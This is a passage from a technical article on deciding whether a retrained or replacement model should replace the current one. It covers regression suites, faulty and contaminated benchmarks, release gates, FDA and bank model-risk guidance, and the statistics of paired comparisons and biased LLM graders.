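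A team should score hard tasks and routine tasks separately. If the incumbent passes 10 of 50 hard tasks and 198 of 200 routine ones, it scores 208 in total. A candidate that passes 20 hard tasks and 193 routine ones scores 213, which looks like progress even though it passes five fewer routine tasks. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs separate suites for quality and for regressions, according to Anthropic. Anthropic suggests moving a hard task to the regression suite once an agent does it reliably.

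The two groups also need different ways of counting repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure may be enough for a coding tool that can propose several solutions and let the user choose. The company needs the second figure to be close to 100% for blocking a lost card.

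A low score on a hard task can reflect a flaw in the task rather than the model's ability. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. It recommends writing a reference solution that passes all the graders, to prove that the task can be solved.

Tests can also push a model too far in one direction. If a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the team may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. When Anthropic built search tests for its chatbot, it included questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

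### How suites go out of date

The fraud company replaces its test week every Monday, so its main sample keeps up with changes in fraud. The support agent's test set has no such schedule. If the company launches a savings account, customers will ask about it the next day, but the stored questions won't cover it. Google's course recommends updating the data when they no longer match live use and keeping the same threshold for the model. An unchanged model may fail after the update, but the failure is still real because users are now asking the newer questions.

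Some labels are wrong from the start. Cardholders don't notice every small fraudulent charge, so the company records some frauds as honest payments and then penalises any candidate that catches them. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested several leading models of the time on samples from 15 older benchmarks, which are public test sets for comparing models. They then checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. In most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions or recorded answers. One problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies, then asks how many bags there are, and its recorded answer is 2.

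Some of the models' remaining errors were real mistakes. After the researchers removed the bad questions, they found that several models, asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85% of the time. Wrong labels on a few percent of the questions had hidden this pattern. The method can't find a wrong label that every model agrees with, so the true number of wrong labels is probably higher.

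Grading with code doesn't prevent such errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each graded by running tests on the model's code. OpenAI released it in 2024 after three experts had reviewed every problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently. The review found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. To pass one problem's tests, code had to contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, but the faulty problems found in this review alone make up about 16% of the set.

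OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, so if OpenAI's estimate is right, they must have passed some of the broken ones. This is partly because some tests accepted incomplete work.

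A language model's training data may also include a benchmark's questions and solutions, a problem called contamination, because developers train on huge amounts of public text. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID. High scores on a contaminated benchmark are weak evidence of how well a model will do on code that wasn't in its training data.

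A company's private test cases are safer from contamination than public ones, but the company can still contaminate them itself, for example by copying a test question into the prompt as a worked example. For public tests, OpenAI recommends password protection and marker strings that let developers filter the tests out of training data. OpenAI also commissions new tasks from experts, which is more expensive.

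Even an uncontaminated test stops being useful for comparing models once they have improved enough to all do well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that on 29 of them the top five models' scores were too close together to separate reliably. This was more common among older benchmarks and those with few questions. Keeping the questions secret can prevent contamination, but it made no clear difference to how often scores bunched together, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

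A company may overlook a real improvement if its tests don't include the kind of task on which the new model is better. According to Anthropic, the code-review startup Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model's gains were on longer tasks. Qodo then built a new set of tests. It could reasonably keep the old ones to check for regressions, even if models already score high on them.

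### Refreshing a suite without losing the comparison

Teams usually address all these problems by correcting or removing bad cases and adding new ones from live use, as did some of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues. A company with a chatbot can also get new cases by having the candidate model answer stored conversations again. But after every change to the suite, new scores can't be compared with old ones.

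Suppose the support agent's suite has 200 cases, and the incumbent passes 180 of them (90%). The company adds 40 cases that customers complained about, all of which the incumbent failed. A candidate then passes 182 of the old cases and 16 of the new ones, or 82.5% of the total. This looks like a decline from the incumbent's 90%. But if the company reruns the incumbent on all 240 cases and gets the same results as before, the incumbent scores 75%, which is 7.5 points below the candidate.

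That lead is also misleading. The company collected the 40 new cases from the incumbent's failures and none from the candidate's, so they favour almost any replacement. The candidate leads by only one point on the original 200. The company should therefore score the old failures separately and compare the models overall by running both on a fresh random sample of recent conversations.

Rerunning the production model takes little work compared with checking the test cases. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. It also had AI agents investigate the same tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers found 249 broken tasks and the agent-assisted review found 200. The two overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases. Agents can evidently do much of the searching, but a team that relied on them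 alone would probably leave more bad cases in place.

A company that uses a supplier's model should update its evaluation suite before the supplier retires the old version. After that, the company can't run the old version on new cases, so it can compare the two versions only on cases whose outputs it has saved.

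## What rule must a candidate pass to replace the current model?

Teams can write a gate as an absolute floor, which is a minimum score the candidate must reach regardless of how the incumbent scores, such as recall of at least 75%. They can also compare the candidate with the incumbent, and either limit how far it may fall behind or require it to come out ahead. Both kinds of rule can apply to a single slice, such as gift cards. Teams can also cap response time, computing cost, and the number of cases on which the two models disagree.

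Counting disagreements needs no labels, so the fraud company can check a cap on them the same day instead of waiting six weeks. A better model has to disagree with the old one somewhere, but a very large number of disagreements often means a fault, like the account-age error that made an earlier candidate flag three times as many payments as the incumbent. Even without a fault, staff and customers have to cope with the changes, and some of them will be negative flips.

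Breck and colleagues give an example rule in which the error rate on a slice of the data must be below 5% and must have changed by less than 1% since the last released model. They want to catch cases where accuracy rises by 1% overall but falls by 50% in one country, often because part of the training data went missing or arrived late. A team that copies the rule has to decide whether 1% means one percentage point or 1% of the previous error rate. If a slice's error rate was 4%, the first reading allows it to rise to just under 5%, and the second to just under 4.04%.

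Teams that use both a minimum score to catch slow decline and a comparison with the current model to catch sudden drops recommend a loose minimum and a tighter limit on the comparison. The minimum has to be loose because the test data vary. In a week when thieves try something new, every model scores lower, and a minimum just under last week's score would block candidates that are no worse than the current model. Comparing both models on the same week's data largely removes this effect, so the team can set a tighter limit. Teams can also use both checks for speed and memory use, with a comparison to earlier versions to catch a sudden jump and a preset limit to catch a slow leak.

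### How small losses add up

A floor doesn't stop a run of small losses until a candidate scores below it. Suppose the fraud company from the earlier example starts again from 80% recall, but now tolerates a loss of 0.5 points per release instead of one. One release drops an expensive input, the next uses fewer decision trees to save time, and so on. Each release lowers recall by 0.5 points, so after ten releases it is 75%. Every candidate passed the comparison and met the 75% floor. The company now misses 500 frauds a week instead of 400, although nobody decided that this was acceptable.

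The company could raise the floor whenever the model improves, but in a hard week even a good candidate could fall below a floor close to the current score. It could instead compare each candidate with an older version as well as with the incumbent. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, recommends that manufacturers of medical software test each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. If the fraud company had allowed a total loss of at most one point since its January release, it would have blocked the third of those ten candidates.

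The floor is still necessary. When the company reruns January's model on this week's payments, both models face the same fraud, and the difference shows how much the company's own changes have hurt performance. But January's model also gets worse as fraud changes. If it now catches only 60% of frauds, a candidate that catches 61% passes the comparison, and only the floor would block it.

### Better, or no worse

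A superiority rule requires the candidate to be better than the current model, while a non-inferiority rule allows it to be worse by up to a margin the team agreed on in advance.

A superiority rule suits a change that costs money or adds risk. Say the fraud company is considering a neural network that would cost $200,000 a year more to run than its decision trees, and each extra fraud caught saves $150. To cover the added cost, the network has to catch 26 more frauds a week, which is a gain of 1.3 points of recall, so the company should require at least that much improvement.

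A superiority rule would be a mistake for a routine retrain. When fraud hasn't changed much, a model retrained on one more week of data is about as good as the last one, so chance decides which scores higher. The rule would block about half of the retrains while the model in production got older. The case for non-inferiority is even clearer for a security fix. If attackers can break into the server through the software that runs the model, the company wants the repaired version even if it catches slightly fewer frauds.

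The margin is the largest drop in performance that the company will accept in exchange for the update. A margin of 0.5 points allows ten more missed frauds a week, which would cost $1,500. The company should set the margin before testing, because anyone who wants the release could argue, after seeing the results, for a margin that lets it through. The company also has to show that the drop is within the margin. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, since a small test can miss a large drop.

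Many updates aim to improve one thing without making another worse, so a team may need both rules at once. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices. Its examples use sensitivity, the medical name for recall, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the software does not flag.

| Device | Planned change | Rule for releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retrain to reduce false alarms | Significantly fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's |
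| Ultrasound assistant that highlights possible abnormalities in the shoulder | Retrain to improve accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity both significantly better |
| Skin-lesion analyser | Run on more phones and tablets | A set minimum performance on each new type of device |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Process images faster | Sensitivity and specificity no lower than a set level |

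The monitor's rule makes sense because staff may start to ignore a device that raises too many false alarms. A manufacturer could easily reduce false alarms by making the device less sensitive, so the margin on sensitivity limits how far sensitivity can fall.

### One gate and two candidates

The fraud company now writes down a complete gate for its weekly retrains. Since these are routine, it uses non-inferiority margins throughout. This Monday the team trained two candidates. It added several thousand gift-card frauds to candidate A's training data because the incumbent handles gift cards poorly. Candidate B is an ordinary retrain. The test week contains 2,000 frauds, including 300 involving gift cards and 200 involving hotel bookings.

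| Check | Rule | Incumbent | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | At least 75% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 80.5% |
| Recall compared with the incumbent | At most 0.5 points lower | – | 2.0 higher | 0.5 higher |
| Recall compared with January's model | At most 1 point lower | 1.0 higher | 3.0 higher | 1.5 higher |
| Precision | At least 75% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Recall on the worst slice | At least 60% | 70% (gift cards) | 65% (hotels) | 71% (gift cards) |
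| Largest drop in recall on any slice | At most 5 points | – | **15 points (hotels)** | 1 point (hotels) |
| Payments on which it disagrees with the incumbent | At most 800 | – | 595 | 310 |
| Time within which it scores 99% of payments | At most 100 milliseconds | 62 | 71 | 64 |
| Computing cost per million payments | At most 10% above the incumbent | $40 | $43 | $41 |
| Result | | | Blocked | Goes on to the shadow test |

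Candidate A catches 255 of the gift-card frauds, up from 210, but only 130 of the hotel frauds, down from 160. The hotel decline exceeds the limit on how far a slice may drop, so the candidate fails, although it passes every other check, including the 60% floor for slices.

The gate has blocked candidate A, which catches 1,640 frauds to B's 1,610. At $150 per fraud, choosing B costs the company about $4,500 a week. The company keeps the slice rule partly because hotels might leave for a competitor if their losses rose by three quarters, and partly because a change that large may mean something is broken. If it cared only about total losses, it could reasonably drop the rule. The team should check whether some hotel payments are missing from A's training data. If they are, adding them back may produce a model that does well on both slices.

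If nothing is broken, the team could use A for most payments and keep the incumbent for hotels. On the test week, that combination would have caught 1,670 frauds, more than any of the three models alone. But the company would have to maintain two models and put the combination through the gate as a new candidate.

### How a pipeline approves or vetoes a model

Google's TFX (TensorFlow Extended) platform can apply a gate like this automatically, using a component described in TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component*. The Evaluator scores the new model and a baseline model on the same data, overall and on any slices the team has listed. If the results meet the team's thresholds, the Evaluator marks the new model as "blessed". A later component, the Pusher, sends a model to production only if it has this mark.

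TensorFlow also recommends an optional check called the InfraValidator, which confirms that the production system can run the model. An accurate model can still fail this check. Breck and colleagues explain that engineers may change the code that builds models more often than the code that serves them. A new model may then depend on an operation that the older server doesn't have, so the server can't load it.

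The sample settings in TensorFlow's guide to the Evaluator require a candidate's accuracy to be at least 0.5 and no more than 0.0000000001 below the baseline's, which in practice rules out any drop. The sample also slices the data by the hour in which a trip starts, and the Evaluator applies its checks to every slice. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline would do a little better in some hours and a little worse in others. If it had an independent 50% chance of passing in each of the 24 hours, it would pass in all of them about once in 17 million attempts. The sample is meant to show developers how to write the settings, but a team that copied it for routine retrains could block nearly all of them.

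The sample's baseline is the most recently blessed model, which may not be the one in production. If the InfraValidator rejects a blessed model, it never reaches production, but the next candidate still has to match it. A team that wants to protect its users from regressions should use the production model as the baseline.

### When there is no incumbent

On the first run there is no baseline, so the Evaluator skips the comparison and applies only the floor. In TensorFlow's sample the floor is 50% accuracy, which the fraud company's useless model would pass by flagging nothing. A first launch therefore needs a more carefully chosen floor than later releases do.

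The team can't know before training what level it will achieve, but it can work out what level would be worth having. Suppose that each flag costs the fraud company $4 in reviewers' time, that holding up an honest customer costs another $30 in lost business, and that catching a fraud saves $150. If the model's precision is p, the average value of a flag in dollars is

150p − 30(1 − p) − 4 = 180p − 34.

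This is positive when p is above about 19%, so below that level the company would do better without the model. The company will probably set its minimum precision higher, because at 19% it would delay about four honest customers for every fraud it caught.

A neural network that breaks even may still be more complicated than the fraud company needs. Before launching its first one, the company could require it to beat a linear model with few inputs by enough to pay for the extra engineering and computing, just as it would if the linear model were already in production. The team can then base later thresholds on the first version's quality at launch.

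### Who may override a failed gate

Sometimes a team should release a candidate that falls below the required minimum, because the current model has fallen even further below it. The company has to decide in advance who can approve such a release, because the engineers who built the candidate want it to go live.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued guidance saying that people with no stake in the result should generally validate models (OCC, 2011). Risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They could also grant temporary exceptions to the normal validation process, with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the work and limits on how the bank used the model in the meantime. If validation found serious problems, the bank should fix them before using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints.

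The regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still generally expects banks to validate a model before first using it, but says an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. In that case, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The new guidance places less weight on who validates the model, and says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff.

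Medical device makers have much less freedom when they use an FDA-authorised change plan. If an update fails the plan's criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not implement the update. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Without a restriction like this, a team could keep retesting a model until it passed. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to 23%.

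For the fraud company, a sensible policy would let the head of risk, but not the head of the modelling team, approve an exception. The approval would state the reason, limit the candidate to a share of payments and expire after two weeks. The company should also record which checks it overrides. The OCC recommended similar records for cases where staff overrule a model's output, because frequent overrides often mean the model needs revising. Similarly, if the company keeps overriding the hotel check and nothing bad follows, its limit is probably too tight.

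### Medical devices: fixing the criteria before the update

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for software that improves through frequent retraining. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer ask once, in advance, for permission to make a specified set of updates.

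The plan's three parts list the changes the manufacturer intends to make, describe how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks, including those of making all the changes together. The testing part states the measures, statistical tests and pass criteria. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then release any listed update that passes, without a new application.

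Manufacturers propose the pass mark for each device, and the FDA decides whether it is good enough. The FDA's examples use letters in place of numbers, such as a baseline sensitivity of y% and a margin of z%, but it says a real plan should give specific values whenever possible. Agreeing on the values in advance stops the manufacturer from choosing a convenient margin after seeing the results, but it relies on reviewers recognising when a proposed margin is too generous.

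A good score isn't always enough to release an update under the plan. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of the intensive-care monitor retrains its model and finds that the new version can predict instability before it begins. The company can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan didn't include it or any method of testing it. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one specified in its plan. Although the plan listed the update, the company has to apply again because it can no longer carry out the test that the FDA approved.

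The FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the current version keeps the central rule that a change needs a new submission if it isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can instead submit each significant change separately.

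RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that most manufacturers of devices with AI features were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity". One reason may be that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before the first version reaches any patients. Some manufacturers may also not intend to retrain their models.

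### Banks: comparing a model with its challengers

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and detect fraud. They often run an alternative model, called a challenger, alongside the one in use. For fifteen years the main US guidance on such comparisons was a document that the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12.

That document described two kinds of comparison. In benchmarking, a bank compares its model's outputs with those of another model, such as a vendor's, or with outside data, such as credit bureau records. A large difference should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't show which model is wrong. Close agreement is only limited evidence that both are right, and the OCC warned banks not to be too reassured by it.

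The other comparison, parallel outcomes analysis, came close to a superiority rule. A bank that adjusted a model was expected to compare the forecasts of the original and adjusted versions with what actually happened. If the adjusted version did not outperform the original, it probably needed further changes, or even a complete redesign, before replacing it. Taken literally, this would hold back a routinely retrained model that performed as well as the original. The test can also take years, since a bank may have to wait that long to find out whether borrowers repay their loans. For models that forecast far ahead, the OCC recommended early-warning measures that start soon after a model's introduction, in addition to the full test.

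The April 2026 replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, doesn't require a new version to outperform the old one or say that a bank should maintain a challenger, though banks can still do both. It mentions "benchmarking to other models" as one practical way to assess some models, and it keeps the general advice to compare outputs with real outcomes. A bank that already has a working comparison has little reason to abandon it.

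The new guidance also puts less pressure on banks to follow it. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets and says supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, says this is because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. If the fraud company were a large bank, the guidance would apply to its fraud model but not to its support agent. The bank would have to rely on its own risk policies to decide what a replacement agent must pass.

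## How much test data does it take to tell two models apart?

The fraud company's gate allows a candidate's recall to be at most 0.5 points below the incumbent's. But the test week is only a sample of the fraud the company faces, and another week would have given a different gap between the same two models. Before the company draws conclusions from a gap, it needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

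### Counting only the disagreements

On a later Monday, the test week again contains 2,000 frauds. The incumbent catches 1,600 of them and the candidate catches 1,620, a gain of 1.0 point of recall. The company sorts the frauds by which model caught them:

| | Candidate catches | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent catches | 1,530 | 70 |
| Incumbent misses | 90 | 310 |

The models do equally well on 1,840 of the frauds, so the gap comes entirely from the other 160. The candidate alone catches 90 of those, and the incumbent alone catches 70.

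If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. A fair coin tossed 160 times gives 90 or more heads about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call a difference real, so the company can't yet say the candidate is better. This calculation is a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947.

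The company also wants to know how large the true gain might be. It can score each fraud as +1 if the candidate fixes it, −1 if the candidate breaks it and 0 otherwise, so that the average score is the gain. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured gain and the true one, is then

√(fixes + breaks − (fixes − breaks)²/N) / N = √(160 − 0.2) / 2,000 ≈ 0.63 points,

where N is the number of frauds. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gain will contain the true gain about 95% of the time. Here the range runs from −0.2 to +2.2 points. It includes zero, so the candidate fails a rule that it must be better. The whole range lies above −1, so the candidate passes a rule that it must not be worse by more than 1 point.

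The company's actual gate compares the two scores without accounting for the standard error. With 160 disagreements in a typical week, it would block about a fifth of candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent and pass about a fifth of candidates that are one point worse.

### How many cases a comparison needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out these methods for people who test language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. He also distinguishes paired comparisons, in which both models answer the same questions, from unpaired ones.

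If the fraud company had tested the two models on different weeks, with 2,000 frauds in each, the standard error of the gap would have been about twice the paired figure. A recall of r measured on N frauds has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/N), which is 0.89 points for the incumbent and 0.88 for the candidate. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.89² + 0.88²), or about 1.25 points. The 95% range for the gap would run from −1.5 to +3.5 points, so the candidate would fail even the rule that allows a loss of 1 point. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, so the company would need nearly 8,000 frauds per model to match the paired comparison.

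A week of hard cases lowers both models' scores, and pairing removes most of that effect from the gap between them. In Miller's analysis, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by twice the covariance of the two models' scores, so it helps most when the models tend to fail on the same cases. A team that tests both models on the same cases still loses this advantage if it saves only the totals and not the result on each case.

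A team can also work out in advance how many cases it needs. If the models disagree on a share d of cases and the true gain is g, the number of cases that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level is about 7.85 × d/g². The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the test's power. For a model with recall near 80%, this gives:

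| True gain | Paired, models disagree on 4% of frauds | Paired, models disagree on 8% | Unpaired, frauds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 800 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,300 | 24,600 |
| 0.5 points | 12,600 | 25,100 | 99,500 |

The paired calculation also applies to non-inferiority tests. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the two disagree on 8% of frauds, the company needs about 25,100 frauds, or more than twelve weeks of data, to have an 80% chance of showing that the candidate is less than 0.5 points worse. With one week of data, the smallest margin it could test as reliably is about 1.8 points. The company can widen the margin, accept weaker evidence, or hold out more weeks, which means training on older data. A routine retrain needs fewer frauds to test if it changes few of the model's decisions.

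*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how pairing can help detect a small drop in accuracy. The Amazon researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, on 25,282 benchmark questions before and after storing some of its intermediate results with fewer digits. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, which is about four times the paired standard error of 0.19 points but less than twice the unpaired one. The change would have passed under one of the rough rules then in use, which treated any drop under 2 points as negligible.

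Since only disagreements matter, a team can also save computation by leaving out questions on which the models will almost certainly agree. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on a set of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the set but kept 86% of the original model's disagreements with one compressed version and 89% with another. The trimmed set is useful only for comparisons, because a model's score on it no longer estimates its accuracy on the full set.

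### When the same prompt gets different answers

The fraud model gives a payment the same score every time, but a language model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the card company's support agent handles each of 200 test conversations correctly 80% of the time. If the company runs the unchanged agent through the test twice, about 32 conversations will go from right to wrong and another 32 from wrong to right.

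Miller separates this randomness from the differences between questions. With K runs of each question on each model, the squared standard error of the gap is

(V + R₁/K + R₂/K) / N.

V measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question, and R₁ and R₂ measure how much each model's answers vary on a single question. More runs reduce the R terms, but only more questions reduce the effect of V. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, more runs could not bring it below about 6.6 points.

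Miller suggests that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions, because detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 under plausible assumptions. But that calculation sets R₁ and R₂ to zero. With the randomness assumed in the 198-question example and one run per question, detecting the same gap takes about 3,900 questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variation across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Variation between runs was usually larger than the variation that came from the choice of questions, so repeated runs are often worth paying for. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 questions. For a typical pair of models that solve about half of them, Wang estimates the smallest gap that would count as significant at the 5% level:

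| Method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

Wang also found that when each model answers each question once, the paired standard error of the gap is roughly the standard error of one model's score. Pairing alone therefore roughly halves the number of questions needed. It cuts the amount of test data the fraud company needs by three quarters, because two versions of a fraud model disagree less than two unrelated language models do. All Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for tasks such as judging tone.

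Agents' results vary a lot between runs because an early difference can change the rest of the task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, by three models in two software setups. Scores based on a single run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked, and their standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. If two equally good agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their single-run scores will still differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Published improvements of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise.

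Temperature 0 doesn't make answers fully repeatable, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama at this setting, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Switching hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. This is one reason a cap on disagreements can't replace a comparison of scores. In the same experiments, 8.7% of results changed for one compressed version that was no worse overall, and 9.0% changed for the version that lost 0.79 points.

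Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the model being tested and can make the score depend more on which questions are chosen. If a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at temperature 0 it may always get the first right and the second wrong. The team should test at the temperature it will use in the product and average over several runs.

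### When test cases are related

These formulas all assume that each case is a separate draw from the pool. Suppose instead that the fraud company's 2,000 frauds came from 400 stolen cards, with five payments on each, and that the candidate always fixed or broke all five together. The 90 fixes and 70 breaks would then be 18 fixed cards and 14 broken ones. The gain would still be 1.0 point, but its standard error would be √32/400, or 1.4 points. The 95% range would reach down to −1.8 points, so the candidate would fail the rule that allows a loss of 1 point.

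Reading tests have the same problem when they ask several questions about one passage. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how closely the scores in each group move together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised an Anthropic model's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Clustering nearly doubled the standard error on a maths test that puts the same 250 problems in ten languages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. A team that writes twenty variations of each complaint to test its support agent should therefore use the number of complaints as its sample size, or at least group the variations by complaint when it calculates the standard error.

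### When the grader makes mistakes

More cases reduce random error, but they don't correct a grader that is wrong in a consistent direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a model grader by two rates. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is truly good, the grader will on average pass

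p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The company's current grader passed 171 of 180 good answers and failed 12 of 20 bad ones, so q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.60. Each point of true improvement adds only 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55 points to the score. A true 2-point gain therefore raises the score by only 1.1 points, so the company needs roughly three times as many conversations to detect it.

Lee and colleagues reverse the formula to recover the true share:

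θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the reported score of 89.5%, this gives 0.495/0.55, or 90%, which matches the experts' marks. But the company estimated specificity from only 20 bad answers, so the estimate could easily be off by 10 points or more. Lee and colleagues therefore account for the uncertainty in both rates when they calculate the error range. In one of their examples, a team needs people to mark about 200 answers to get a range narrower than 10 points, even if the grader marks an unlimited number. They suggest marking a small sample first, then collecting more of whichever kind of answer, good or bad, adds most to the uncertainty.

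This correction can be badly wrong when the grader's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose 90% of both support agents' answers are good, but the candidate writes more persuasively, so the grader passes 80% of its bad answers and only 40% of the incumbent's. The incumbent would score 89.5% and the candidate 93.5%. The company would see a 4-point improvement that doesn't exist, and testing on more conversations would only make it more confident in that result.

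Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse real example. Of two small language models, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. But one model grader scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen and another scored it 11.5 points lower, and both 95% ranges excluded zero. Both graders passed too many of Gemma's wrong answers and failed many right ones. When Fiedler corrected the scores using one set of error rates for both models, the false deficits grew to 33 and 22 points.

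A safer method starts from the experts' marks on each model's own answers and uses the grader's marks on the remaining answers only to refine the estimate. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring q₀ + q₁ − 1 separately for each model and making weaker claims when the value is low or differs between the models. For the support agent, the company should have its experts mark answers from both the incumbent and the candidate before it trusts a small gap.

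Code graders can have the same faults. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged that the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that check so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Infrastructure failures can also distort a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that, because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A team with this problem should compare the models only on problems both attempted, since 23 missing problems could change a score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

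### Twenty checks at once

Suppose the fraud company checks recall in twenty slices of its data and blocks a release if any slice shows a drop that would occur by chance only 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent in every slice passes all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the company blocks it 64% of the time. Real slices often overlap, which lowers this figure, but it usually stays well above 5%.

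The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the checks. A drop in any one slice then blocks a release only if the probability of a drop that large arising by chance is at most 0.25%, and the whole gate raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. But the company needs about 2.2 times as much data in each slice to detect a real drop with the same 80% power.

A fixed limit has a similar problem, because results vary more on small slices. Suppose the company blocks any candidate that loses more than 5 points on a slice, and two equally good models disagree on 8% of frauds. A slice with 200 frauds would trigger a false alarm less than 1% of the time, but one with 50 would trigger one about 10% of the time. With twenty slices of 50, the company would block nearly nine out of ten candidates that are as good as the current model. It could merge small slices, or use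 several weeks of data for them.

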